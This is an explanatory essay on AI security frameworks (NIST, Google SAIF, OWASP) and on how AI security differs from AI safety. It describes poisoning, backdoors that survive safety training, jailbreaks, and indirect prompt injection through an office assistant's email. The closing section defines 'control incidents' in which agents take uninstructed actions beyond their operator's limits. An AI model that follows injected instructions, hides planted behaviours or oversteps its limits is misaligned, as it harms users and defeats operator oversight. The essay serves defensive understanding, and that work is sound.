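# Frameworks for the security of AI systems, and how security differs from safety

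## What an AI system consists of and what can be attacked

AI security is the work of protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems against people who attack, steal or misuse them. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since an AI system runs on servers, sits behind passwords and exchanges data with other software. Unlike a conventional program, which programmers write line by line, an AI model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits the examples in its training data. Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, therefore adds data, training and model development, each a new target for attackers, to the code, infrastructure and applications that security teams already protect.

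Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, when the targets were programs that learned to recognise computer worms and spam. It counts more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

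US government documents from late 2026 use "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier ones used "AI". An executive order of September 2026 changed the name but kept the legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" covers three different jobs, and a product or policy that does one may do nothing for the others. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft that adapts the agency's general cybersecurity guidance to AI, gives each job a one-word name.

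"Secure" means protecting the AI systems an organisation builds or buys, along with their supply chains and the other systems and data they rely on. An insurer that uses a model to set premiums has to do this, as does a power company that uses one to balance its grid.

"Defend" means using AI to do security work. A security team may get more alerts in a day than its staff can read. A model can sort real threats from noise, rank them and suggest responses during an attack.

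"Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing malicious emails or to find software weaknesses faster. The victim may not use any AI. A small firm with only email and a website still has to expect faster and more numerous attacks from people who previously lacked the skill.

The jobs overlap, because a model that sorts security alerts is itself an AI system, and an attacker who can fool it can get past the people who rely on it. When NIST announced the draft, Cuthill said that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three. But an AI tool that catches fraudulent email does not help a company protect its own chatbot, so it is useful to know which job a piece of advice is about. The subject here is securing AI systems. NIST has not finished the profile, and its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

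### The parts of a system

The running example is an office assistant, built on a language model, that reads a company's incoming email, can search the company's files and can send messages. An employee might ask it which customers are waiting for an answer, then have it look up their contracts and answer the easy emails. The example is realistic. Megas and colleagues list summarising and drafting email among the everyday uses of AI, and Vassilev and colleagues describe language models connected to company documents, databases and outside applications.

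The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer. The software that gives the model its tools is called "scaffolding" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint guidance from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Google divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application. A slightly finer division makes it easier to see what an attacker could want.

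An AI system starts with training data. A large language model learns from an enormous body of general text, much of it from the public web, and then from smaller sets of examples that people write or rate to shape its answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) may need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. No staff could read that much, and anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of contributing to it. An attacker may therefore want to add text that changes how the finished model behaves. Attackers may also want to extract the training data, which can include medical records or, in the case of the office assistant, years of the company's own correspondence.

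The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying its developer or passing through the developer's filters. They can also train it further until it no longer refuses anything. The file is therefore worth stealing both for the money spent on producing it and for what the model can do with its restraints removed. An attacker who can change the file can plant a behaviour in the model for the owner to deploy.

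Attackers can also target the model while it is in use. Each time it runs, the model takes in the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any accompanying documents, and produces an output. Attackers at this stage need only the access an ordinary customer has. They may want an answer the developer has tried to rule out, the hidden system prompt, or fragments of the training data. Some may only want to make the service slow and expensive by sending requests that take a lot of computing to answer.

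An application surrounds the model. In the office assistant, this software fetches the mail, finds the files relevant to a question and gives them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It also decides what happens to the output. The file store and other people's conversations are obvious targets. The path from the model's output to other programs is a less obvious one. If the application runs a command that the model has written and nobody checks it, anyone who can influence the model's output can also influence the company's computers.

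Tools make hijacking an assistant more serious because they let it act on the company's behalf. An outsider has no permission to search the company's files or send mail in its name, but the assistant does, and an attacker who steers the assistant can use its permissions. The value of a hijacked assistant therefore depends more on what the company lets it access than on how capable the model is. If the same assistant could also pay invoices, it would attract a different kind of attacker.

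Suppliers are involved in nearly every part of an AI system. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, so the company with the office assistant may have made none of its parts. It may rent the model from one firm, install plug-ins from another and rely on free software libraries that volunteers maintain. An attacker who corrupts a supplier can reach all of its customers at once. Checking what a supplier provides is also hard, and researchers have found that behaviours hidden in a ready-made model can survive both the customer's own further training and additional safety training.

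An AI system also has the weaknesses of any other computer system. Someone who steals an administrator's password can copy the model's weights without knowing any machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to the existing literature on cybersecurity. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide from a community of software security practitioners, covers them along with attacks through a model's input and attacks during its development. This wider scope is more useful to someone who has to protect a real system.

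### The basic vocabulary

An asset is anything of value that an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) lists applications, systems, equipment and staff as examples. For a company that develops AI, the model weights are an asset. For the company with the office assistant, the most important assets may be the contracts in the file store rather than any part of the AI.

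CISA defines an attacker as a party who acts with malicious intent to compromise an information system. A fraudster who emails the office assistant to try to get it to send back a customer list is an attacker, but an employee who mistakenly asks for the wrong file and sends it to the wrong person is not, even if the damage is the same.

A vulnerability is a fault, weakness or flaw in a system, and TechTarget's *Risk assessment vs. threat modeling* adds that it can be in a process, such as how a company installs updates, as well as in hardware or software. One of the most important vulnerabilities in language models is that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in an email can affect the model as an instruction from its developer would. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text entered on a website runs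 as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model takes in everything as one run of text.

Megas and colleagues describe weaknesses in AI systems as more dependent on context, less predictable, and harder to verify, diagnose and document than those in other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or the data used to build it, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

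A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can access and what they know. NIST's online glossary defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that looks at both the attacking and the defending side. For the office assistant, a threat model might describe an outsider who can send email to the company, has no password, does not know the assistant's instructions and wants a copy of a particular contract. A filter on incoming mail helps against this outsider but not much against a dishonest employee who is already allowed to search most of the files, so calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker.

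Three properties describe what a defender is trying to preserve, and CISA's definition of an attack names all of them:

- Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. The office assistant loses it when it sends a contract to someone with no right to see it.
- Integrity means that data and behaviour stay unaltered. If an attacker gets the assistant to report a supplier's bank account number wrongly, the employee who trusts the summary pays the wrong person.
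- Availability means that the service keeps running. An attacker who floods the assistant with long, costly requests can leave staff unable to use it.

The research literature often uses "privacy" in place of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues explain that their field uses the word for both secrets about a model, such as its weights, and personal information that leaks from the training data.

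### Five kinds of attack

The same few attack names recur in every framework. The definitions below follow the March 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft revision that focuses on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December.

- Poisoning is interference with a model during training, either through the training data or through the model itself. The result may be a model that does badly at everything, or one that behaves normally until a particular word or pattern appears.
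- Evasion is the use of altered input to cause a wrong output from a trained model. In the best-known cases, small changes to images led vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs.
- Model extraction is an attempt to work out a model's design or weights, for instance by sending it many queries and studying the answers. It differs from copying the file off a server, which is theft of the familiar kind.
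- A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to give output that its guardrails should prevent. Guardrails are the refusals that developers train into a model and the filters they place around it.
- Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour against its developer's intent. It takes advantage of the way applications join untrusted text to the developer's instructions, and it is indirect when the text arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

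Jailbreaks and prompt injection are easy to confuse, partly because an injected text can itself contain a jailbreak. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the developer has forbidden, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is usually a victim. For example, an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and one of the emails contains instructions that a stranger wrote for the model. The assistant starts to follow them with the employee's permissions. The stranger needed only the company's email address to do this, and never had to log in to anything.

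## How security differs from safety

AI safety aims to keep an AI system from causing harm, whether or not anyone attacks it, while AI security deals only with deliberate attacks. People in the field mostly agree on what security means but agree much less on what safety covers. The experts in Axios' February 2025 report *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* all took security to mean protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. Some defined a safe system as one that works reliably, such as a self-driving car that stops at red lights. Others also counted deepfakes and biased decisions as safety problems.

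The confusion can leave a gap in the rules. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers campaign for "AI safety" regulation, assuming this covers attacks. The policymakers are used to handling accidents and attacks separately, so they write rules about accidents. Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers already had to manage risk under Food and Drug Administration quality rules, but the agency still had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on it in 2022.

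### Drawing the line by intent

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, the environment or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. It is secure if it withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operation and maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability despite them.

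Their premise is that accidents and attacks need different tools, and they illustrate it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. The line is noisy and may garble a character, so Alice runs the message through a public formula that produces a short number, called a checksum, and sends both. Bob applies the same formula to the message he receives. If his number differs from hers, he knows something changed on the way.

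A checksum does not protect against Eve, who wants to alter the message on purpose. She can write her own version, use the same public formula to compute a matching checksum, and send Bob both. Alice instead needs a message authentication code, which she computes from the message and a secret key she shares only with Bob. Eve can still change the message, but she cannot produce a matching code without the key.

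An authentication code detects both tampering and noise, but the sender and receiver have to share a secret key and guard it. AI developers have no single tool that protects against both attacks and accidental faults. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model heavily to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Openness about how a model works helps safety but may harm security, because it lets engineers find faults more easily and may also show attackers where to look.

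A system can be safe without being secure, or the reverse. A self-driving car may drive well in normal traffic but be vulnerable to remote hacking. A medical system may keep its records secret but give worse advice to some patients because of bias in its training. Either kind of weakness can also lead to the other. A hacker who takes over the car can crash it, and a propagandist who knows which way a model is biased can exploit the bias.

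Intent is a natural way to distinguish security from safety, but defenders often cannot tell what a user intends. Qi and colleagues point to people who feed a chatbot strange or provocative input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay. Some of Tay's users wanted to break it and others were only playing, but Microsoft had the same problem with both.

The definitions also do not clearly cover some kinds of misuse. Suppose someone asks an ordinary chatbot to help write a fraudulent letter, and it does. This is not a safety failure in Lin and colleagues' strict sense, because the harm is intended. But it is also hard to call it a security failure, because the fraudster has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operation. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security matter, but in their main example the user first has to get past the model's filters,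 so the example does not cover a model without filters.

### Drawing the line by what needs protection

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects the world from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They compare the two fields' objectives, threat models, ways of framing problems, and approaches to governance and liability.

Because their objectives differ, a security failure can occur before any harm does, or without any. Suppose a stranger's email gets the office assistant to ignore its developer's instructions and write a poem. The poem harms nobody, but the stranger has shown that outsiders can control the assistant. Qi and colleagues argue that bypassing a model's guardrails with a jailbreak is likewise a failure in its own right, even if the answer the user gets is useless. They think such failures are worth studying now, while the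 harm is moderate, because more capable models will raise the stakes.

When an attack causes harm, the attacker first compromises some property of the system, the system then behaves abnormally, and someone outside it gets hurt. Security deals with the first step and safety with the last, which is why Qi and colleagues call security a frequent precondition of safety. It is not always a precondition, because a thief can copy a model's weights without changing how the original works.

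This distinction also leaves some cases unclear. Taken literally, "outsiders" excludes dishonest employees, whom Lin and colleagues list among the adversaries. An engineer who publishes the weights by mistake is neither malicious nor an outsider, but the company's security team would still have to deal with the result.

The threat models differ because most safety work assumes no adversary and typically deals with badly specified goals or conditions that the training data did not cover. Security work assumes an adversary who looks for weaknesses and adapts to each defence. Qi and colleagues conclude that a protective measure must be judged separately in each situation. For example, guardrails reduce accidental harm, even though attackers keep getting past them and some critics take this as proof that they are worthless.

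In image recognition, Hendrycks and Dietterich found in 2019 that a defence attackers had already beaten still made a system substantially better at coping with ordinary distortions. The same can be true of an office assistant's filter that holds back outgoing mail containing bank details. A thief who disguises the details will get past it, but it will still catch bank details that an employee sends by attaching the wrong spreadsheet. Removing the filter because a thief can beat it would be a mistake, as would telling the board that it stops thieves.

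### Average case and worst case

Accidents follow patterns. With enough records of ordinary use, engineers can estimate how often each fault will occur and work on the common ones, although a rare disaster may still surprise them. Attackers do not behave like a random sample of users. Qi and colleagues therefore describe safety as a problem about averages and security as a problem about the worst case. If L(x) is the damage that a system does when it receives the input x, the two aims are:

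- Safety: make the average of L(x) as small as possible over the inputs that arrive in ordinary use.
- Security: make the largest L(x) as small as possible over all the inputs that an attacker could choose.

Mathematicians call the security aim a minimax problem, because the defender minimises a maximum that the opponent picks.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the aims of safety and security can be. Qi and colleagues mention a failure that happens by accident once in a million times. If an input triggered a fault in the office assistant at that rate, staff who sent ten million ordinary queries could expect about ten failures. An attacker who knew the input could cause a thousand failures in a thousand attempts.

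Now suppose the assistant has a hundred separate faults of this kind, each with its own trigger. Together they affect one ordinary query in 10,000. The developer fixes half of them, and later all but one.

| Faults left | Accidents in ten million ordinary queries | Random tries needed to hit a fault, on average | Success rate of an attacker who knows a remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
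| 50 | 500 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

Repairing fifty of a system's hundred faults halves the accidents, which benefits the company and its customers, but it may not slow an attacker at all. If the developer chose the repairs without knowing which faults the attacker had found, an attacker who knew one fault has an even chance that it still works, and an attacker who knew five has about a 97 percent chance that at least one does.

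An attacker who knows none of the faults has to search for one, and repairing faults makes that search take longer. A program that sends ten random queries a second would need about 17 minutes on average to hit a fault if there are a hundred, 33 minutes if fifty remain, and 28 hours if only one remains. But real attackers seldom search at random, and once one finds a working input, others can copy it.

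In security, a single successful attack can largely discredit a proposed defence, whereas a safety measure that prevents nine accidents in ten is a success. This contrast is weaker for very rare catastrophes. Some safety researchers worry about an advanced AI system escaping human control. There is no record of such accidents to average over, so these researchers also have to reason about the worst case, even though no outside attacker is involved.

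### Separate rules, separate liability

Established industries often handle accidents and attacks through different institutions. In aviation, safety rules cover aircraft standards and flight procedures, while security consists of passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and armed officers on board. Safety and security staff have different training and answer to different managers.

American research funding for AI shows the same split. Qi and colleagues found that the National Science Foundation's programme for safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on protecting them against adversaries. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded that work through a different programme. Developers' documents could also focus far more on safety than on security. Touvron and colleagues' 2023 technical report on a language model contains 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and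 none of the five is about attacks on AI.

Translation can also obscure the distinction, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). In nuclear diplomacy, American negotiators had to specify which they meant, because the United States could often share methods for preventing accidents but hesitated to share methods for guarding its facilities, which might have exposed its own weak points. Qi and colleagues expect the same problem with international agreements on "AI safety" if one side takes the phrase to cover attacks and the other does not.

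The distinction may also affect legal liability. If a company releases a model with no guardrails and someone is harmed, an American court could hold the company liable, with some caveats. If the company followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails, the court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry has no settled method for stopping such attacks. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky. If courts do excuse companies in the second case, developers will have a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents than to resist attackers.

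### Which field contains the other

Writers on AI relate the two fields in different ways. Some treat security as part of safety, reasoning that if safety means preventing harm of any kind, it includes preventing harm caused by attackers. Qi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Hendrycks and colleagues, who in 2021 placed many security problems under AI safety. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post by outside contributors hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also describes security as a subgroup of safety that involves malicious actors.

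The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known document to use the broad sense of safety. The 2025 edition, which Lin and colleagues cite, treats keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety and covers cyberattacks and disinformation among the risks of malicious use. It defines security much more narrowly, as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

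Some security practitioners take the reverse view and treat safety as part of security. Qi and colleagues cite Thacker (2023) as an example. Someone could easily reach this view by listing everything that might go wrong with a deployed system, since harmful output would be one entry among many.

Others treat safety and security as separate fields. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues treated AI safety mainly as the prevention of accidents, and security as a closely related field. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It refers readers to transport and healthcare for lessons about safety, and to NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework for security. Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes alignment (whether a system pursues the goals people intend), systems safety and security. Lin and colleagues accept that a broad use of "safety" suits public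 debate, but think that research and regulation now need the narrower terms.

Much of this dispute depends on what counts as harm. If a competitor copies a company's model weights and uses them quietly, the company loses money and nobody else notices. People who count the owner's loss as harm can treat the theft as a safety problem, while those who think safety means protecting the public will want security to be a separate field. Qi and colleagues don't settle the dispute, and ask only that any plan for managing AI risk cover both objectives, whatever they are called. That is enough for a company writing its own plan, but less helpful to a government that has to decide what an AI safety institute should work on.

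### How "safety" widened

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses safety engineering, the discipline behind the standards for railways, cars and power stations, as its baseline for what "safety" used to mean. In that discipline, a system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. No system has zero risk, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable, and the answer varies between industries.

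In psychology, "concept creep" is Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the way words about harm come to cover more over time. Researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, including single or unintended acts. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has broadened in both ways since people began applying it to AI.

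The sideways movement added social injustice and existential risk, meaning threats to the survival or future of humanity. For instance, an early description of the UK's AI Safety Institute included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the government to define safety broadly. Its own list ranged from self-driving car crashes to poor working conditions in the AI supply chain.

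Safety engineers have long counted trauma and other severe psychological injury as harm, and they worry about overloading pilots with information. Researchers now also propose testing for milder effects on mental health, such as how chatbots affect users' mood and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli cite one study in which mental health worsened for more than 34 percent of participants who talked regularly with character-based chatbots.

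They see good reasons to define safety more widely. AI systems can cause harms that a signalling system or a power station could not, and under a narrow definition nobody would be responsible for those harms. A wider definition also forces developers to specify which harms they have considered when they argue that a product is safe.

Broadening the meaning of "safety" makes the word less useful. After the international AI Safety Summit of 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the agency that protects American workers from injury responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well. A vague term also makes it easier for a company to present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli take no position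 on whether broadening the term has done more good than harm.

Existential risk looks like an addition because they use safety engineering as the baseline. But Lin and colleagues trace the field of AI safety to discussions in the mid-2000s about hypothetical machines far more capable than people, and in that history the survival of humanity was the original concern. For researchers who came to AI safety that way, bias and emotional wellbeing were the later additions.

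### The renamed institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had set up the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2023. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* quotes him as wanting it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

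On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the risks the institute would study: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

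In these examples the AI system does what its user wants, and the victim is somebody else. "Security" here means national security and protection from crime. This is close to what Megas and colleagues call "thwart", which means preparing for attackers who use AI. It differs from protecting an AI system against attack, since a developer could guard its model weights perfectly and still sell a model that helps customers build weapons. The two jobs sometimes overlap, for instance when a thief steals a model and trains away its refusals.

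The institute's new name misled even specialists. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* said the institute would now be devoted to countering AI cyber threats, which is only one item on the government's list. A British company that wants help protecting its AI office assistant would do better to start with the National Cyber Security Centre, which the government describes as the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI.

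Critics objected mainly to what the institute was giving up. *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, quoted technology experts who worried that the government was turning from safety to national security. One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had asked for the expansive definition two years earlier. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios he feared people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. He doubted the new names would change much, because he thought earlier policy had been largely ineffective.

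Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also told the committee that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Risk from the models themselves is a classic safety concern, which the renamed institute kept.

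The institute's later output mostly supports Kyle. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still gave its aim as AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". The site featured tests of models' hacking ability and large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a subject already on the institute's list when it had "safety" in its name. The critics were right that the institute had dropped bias as a subject. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before their release, so some of its work helps to secure AI systems. They see its main weakness as its lack of legal power to make companies hand over their models for testing.

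The American change was more openly political. In the US Department of Commerce's June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre's tasks included helping to write guidelines for making AI systems more secure, which is AI security in the ordinary sense, and testing models for abilities that could threaten the country, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also to examine AI systems from rival countries for backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone has planted), in which case the suspected attacker is the model's own maker.

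Carvao (2025) read the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry. The centre's tasks fit both readings, since it kept its tests for dangerous capabilities and gained a duty to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

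By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials described an informal arrangement under which it would report to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped it would bring more attention and money.

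The centre is still issuing guidance. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" usually means the extra ability an AI system gives a person to do something, such as make a weapon. Measuring it helps a government judge how dangerous a model would be in the wrong hands, but the model's owner cannot learn from it how to keep attackers out.

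## Cases that fall between safety and security

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm, while Qi and colleagues ask whether the world or the AI system needs protection. Both tests work well when a hacker crashes a self-driving car or when the car misreads a road sign in heavy rain. They help less when a jailbreak produces nothing dangerous, a customer commits fraud with a chatbot that is working properly, or an agent oversteps its limits without being told to.

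### The jailbreak that harms nobody

Critics of jailbreak research often point to its standard demonstration, in which a researcher gets a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. The answers tend to be naive and impractical, so the critics see no real danger. Qi and colleagues think this looks for the failure in the wrong place. Their argument has four steps:

1. The guardrail is a critical property of the system, because whoever runs the product relies on the model's refusals.
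2. A system has integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation.
3. In a jailbreak, someone deliberately manipulates the input so that the guardrail stops doing its job.
4. The system has therefore lost its integrity, which is a security failure whatever the model goes on to write.

The argument does not rely on harm. A burglar who picks the lock of an empty storeroom steals nothing, but the owner learns that the lock can be picked and will want a better one before storing valuables there.

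Some testers already measure safety and security separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes tests for AI systems, distinguishes a safety evaluation, in which testers send hazardous requests in plain form, from a jailbreak evaluation, in which they alter the same requests with an adversarial technique and measure how much worse the system behaves. Suppose one chatbot gives forbidden answers to 2 of 100 plain requests and 30 of 100 altered ones, while another gives them to 20 and 21. The first chatbot is much safer in ordinary use, but its guardrails often fail under attack. The second has poor guardrails even against plain requests, so an attacker gains little by altering them.

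The benchmark does not go as far as Qi and colleagues, because its testers count only answers that violate a written content standard. The testers would not count a case where a user defeats the guardrail but gets a harmless poem.

Judging an agent only by its answer can also miss a serious attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, concludes that an agent may give a safe final response while its planning, memory or use of tools remains compromised. For example, an office assistant could summarize an employee's email well while its memory still holds an attacker's instructions. Anyone who judged the assistant by its summary would record no incident, which is a practical reason to side with Qi and colleagues.

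One objection is that the user is not an intruder, since they have an account and type into the box the company provides. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard, marks each attack on its list by whether it violates the traditional notion of access or authorisation. Most do not, but the paper still calls them attacks. An account gives the user permission to use a chatbot, but not in every possible way.

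The objection has force where nobody but the user has set any rules. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets a user download a model and train away its refusals on a home computer. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws on a common definition of computer security as the enforcement of a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. A breach is any entry into an unauthorised state. Apart from any licence terms, the user sets the policy on a home computer, so it is hard to say whose security has failed. What the user does with the model next may still be a safety problem.

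Another objection is that no secrets leak, the service keeps running, and the weights don't change, so the next customer meets the same guardrails. Qi and colleagues can answer that they define a system's integrity by its function, and the guardrail did not perform its function in that conversation. This answer is consistent, but it relies on a broader idea of tampering than the everyday one.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that harm depends on the context in which someone uses a model's output, and that the model usually cannot see this context. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to trick the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the fraudster does not need to show the model. To avoid writing any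 phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions to the view that a broken guardrail matters little because it prevents so little harm. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so training a model to refuse is important. They put copyrighted text that a model has memorised in the same group. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, disagrees with them less than the titles suggest. It argues that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

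The phishing example is also slightly dated. It fits a chatbot that writes text for someone to paste elsewhere, but an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends out both has most of the relevant context.

Narayanan also co-wrote Qi and colleagues' paper, and the two arguments are compatible. A broken guardrail is a security failure, but how much it matters depends on what people were relying on the guardrail to do. A jailbreak of the office assistant matters little if the guardrail only stops crude jokes, but it is serious if the company has been relying on the guardrail to keep salaries private, even before anyone has read one. Companies have to make the same judgement when they decide which reported flaws to reward.

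### Permitted users with harmful purposes

A customer who wants a phishing email does not need to jailbreak the model. They ask for an email, the model writes a good one, as its developer built it to do, and the recipient loses money.

The two definitions from Lin and colleagues do not clearly cover this customer, who means harm but does not attack the system. In their summary of chatbot risks, they assign the prevention of intentional misuse to security, so they would probably classify phishing as a security problem. That follows from their emphasis on intent, but it gives the security team a job that its usual tools do not fit. The customer did not break through a barrier, so a stronger one would not have helped.

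Singhal starts from other definitions and reaches the opposite conclusion, that the phishing email is a safety matter. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Society's current values determine what is tolerable, and designers have to anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse". People have used every earlier means of writing letters for fraud, so it is foreseeable that they will use chatbots for it too. The email becomes a security matter only if the chatbot's owner has a policy against it, because Singhal measures security against the owner's policy.

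Asking who the victim is helps distinguish these cases. If a salesman has his company's AI assistant compile a customer list the week before he leaves for a competitor, the victim is the company. Its security team would treat this as theft by an insider, even though he is allowed to see every name on the list. When someone uses a chatbot to write a phishing email, the victim is a stranger, and the chatbot's owner loses nothing. The owner may have a duty to that stranger, but this is separate from protecting its own assets. Much of the confusion about misuse comes from using that word for both situations.

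Some misuse involves no malice. Narayanan and Kapoor mention students who have a chatbot do their homework, which the model cannot recognise as homework. A curious user who deliberately gets past a guardrail for fun, without wanting to hurt anyone, is a harder case. If the chatbot then insults other users, as Microsoft's Tay did, Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security both apply, because the user attacked the system deliberately but did not intend the harm. By CISA's definition, this user is not an attacker, because they acted without malice.

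The user's motive makes little difference to the person repairing the guardrail. It matters more in deciding whether to ignore the user, close the account or call the police. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that motive is much easier to judge in retrospect, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account, or at a real disinformation campaign that used the output. A filter processes one request at a time. Definitions that depend on intent are therefore easier to apply in an investigation than in a defence that has to work immediately.

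### Agents that act without instructions

In all of these cases a person wanted something from the system and got it. In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined a kind of event that involves no such person, the "control incident", in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. The limits may be policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, that define the agent's task or keep people in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

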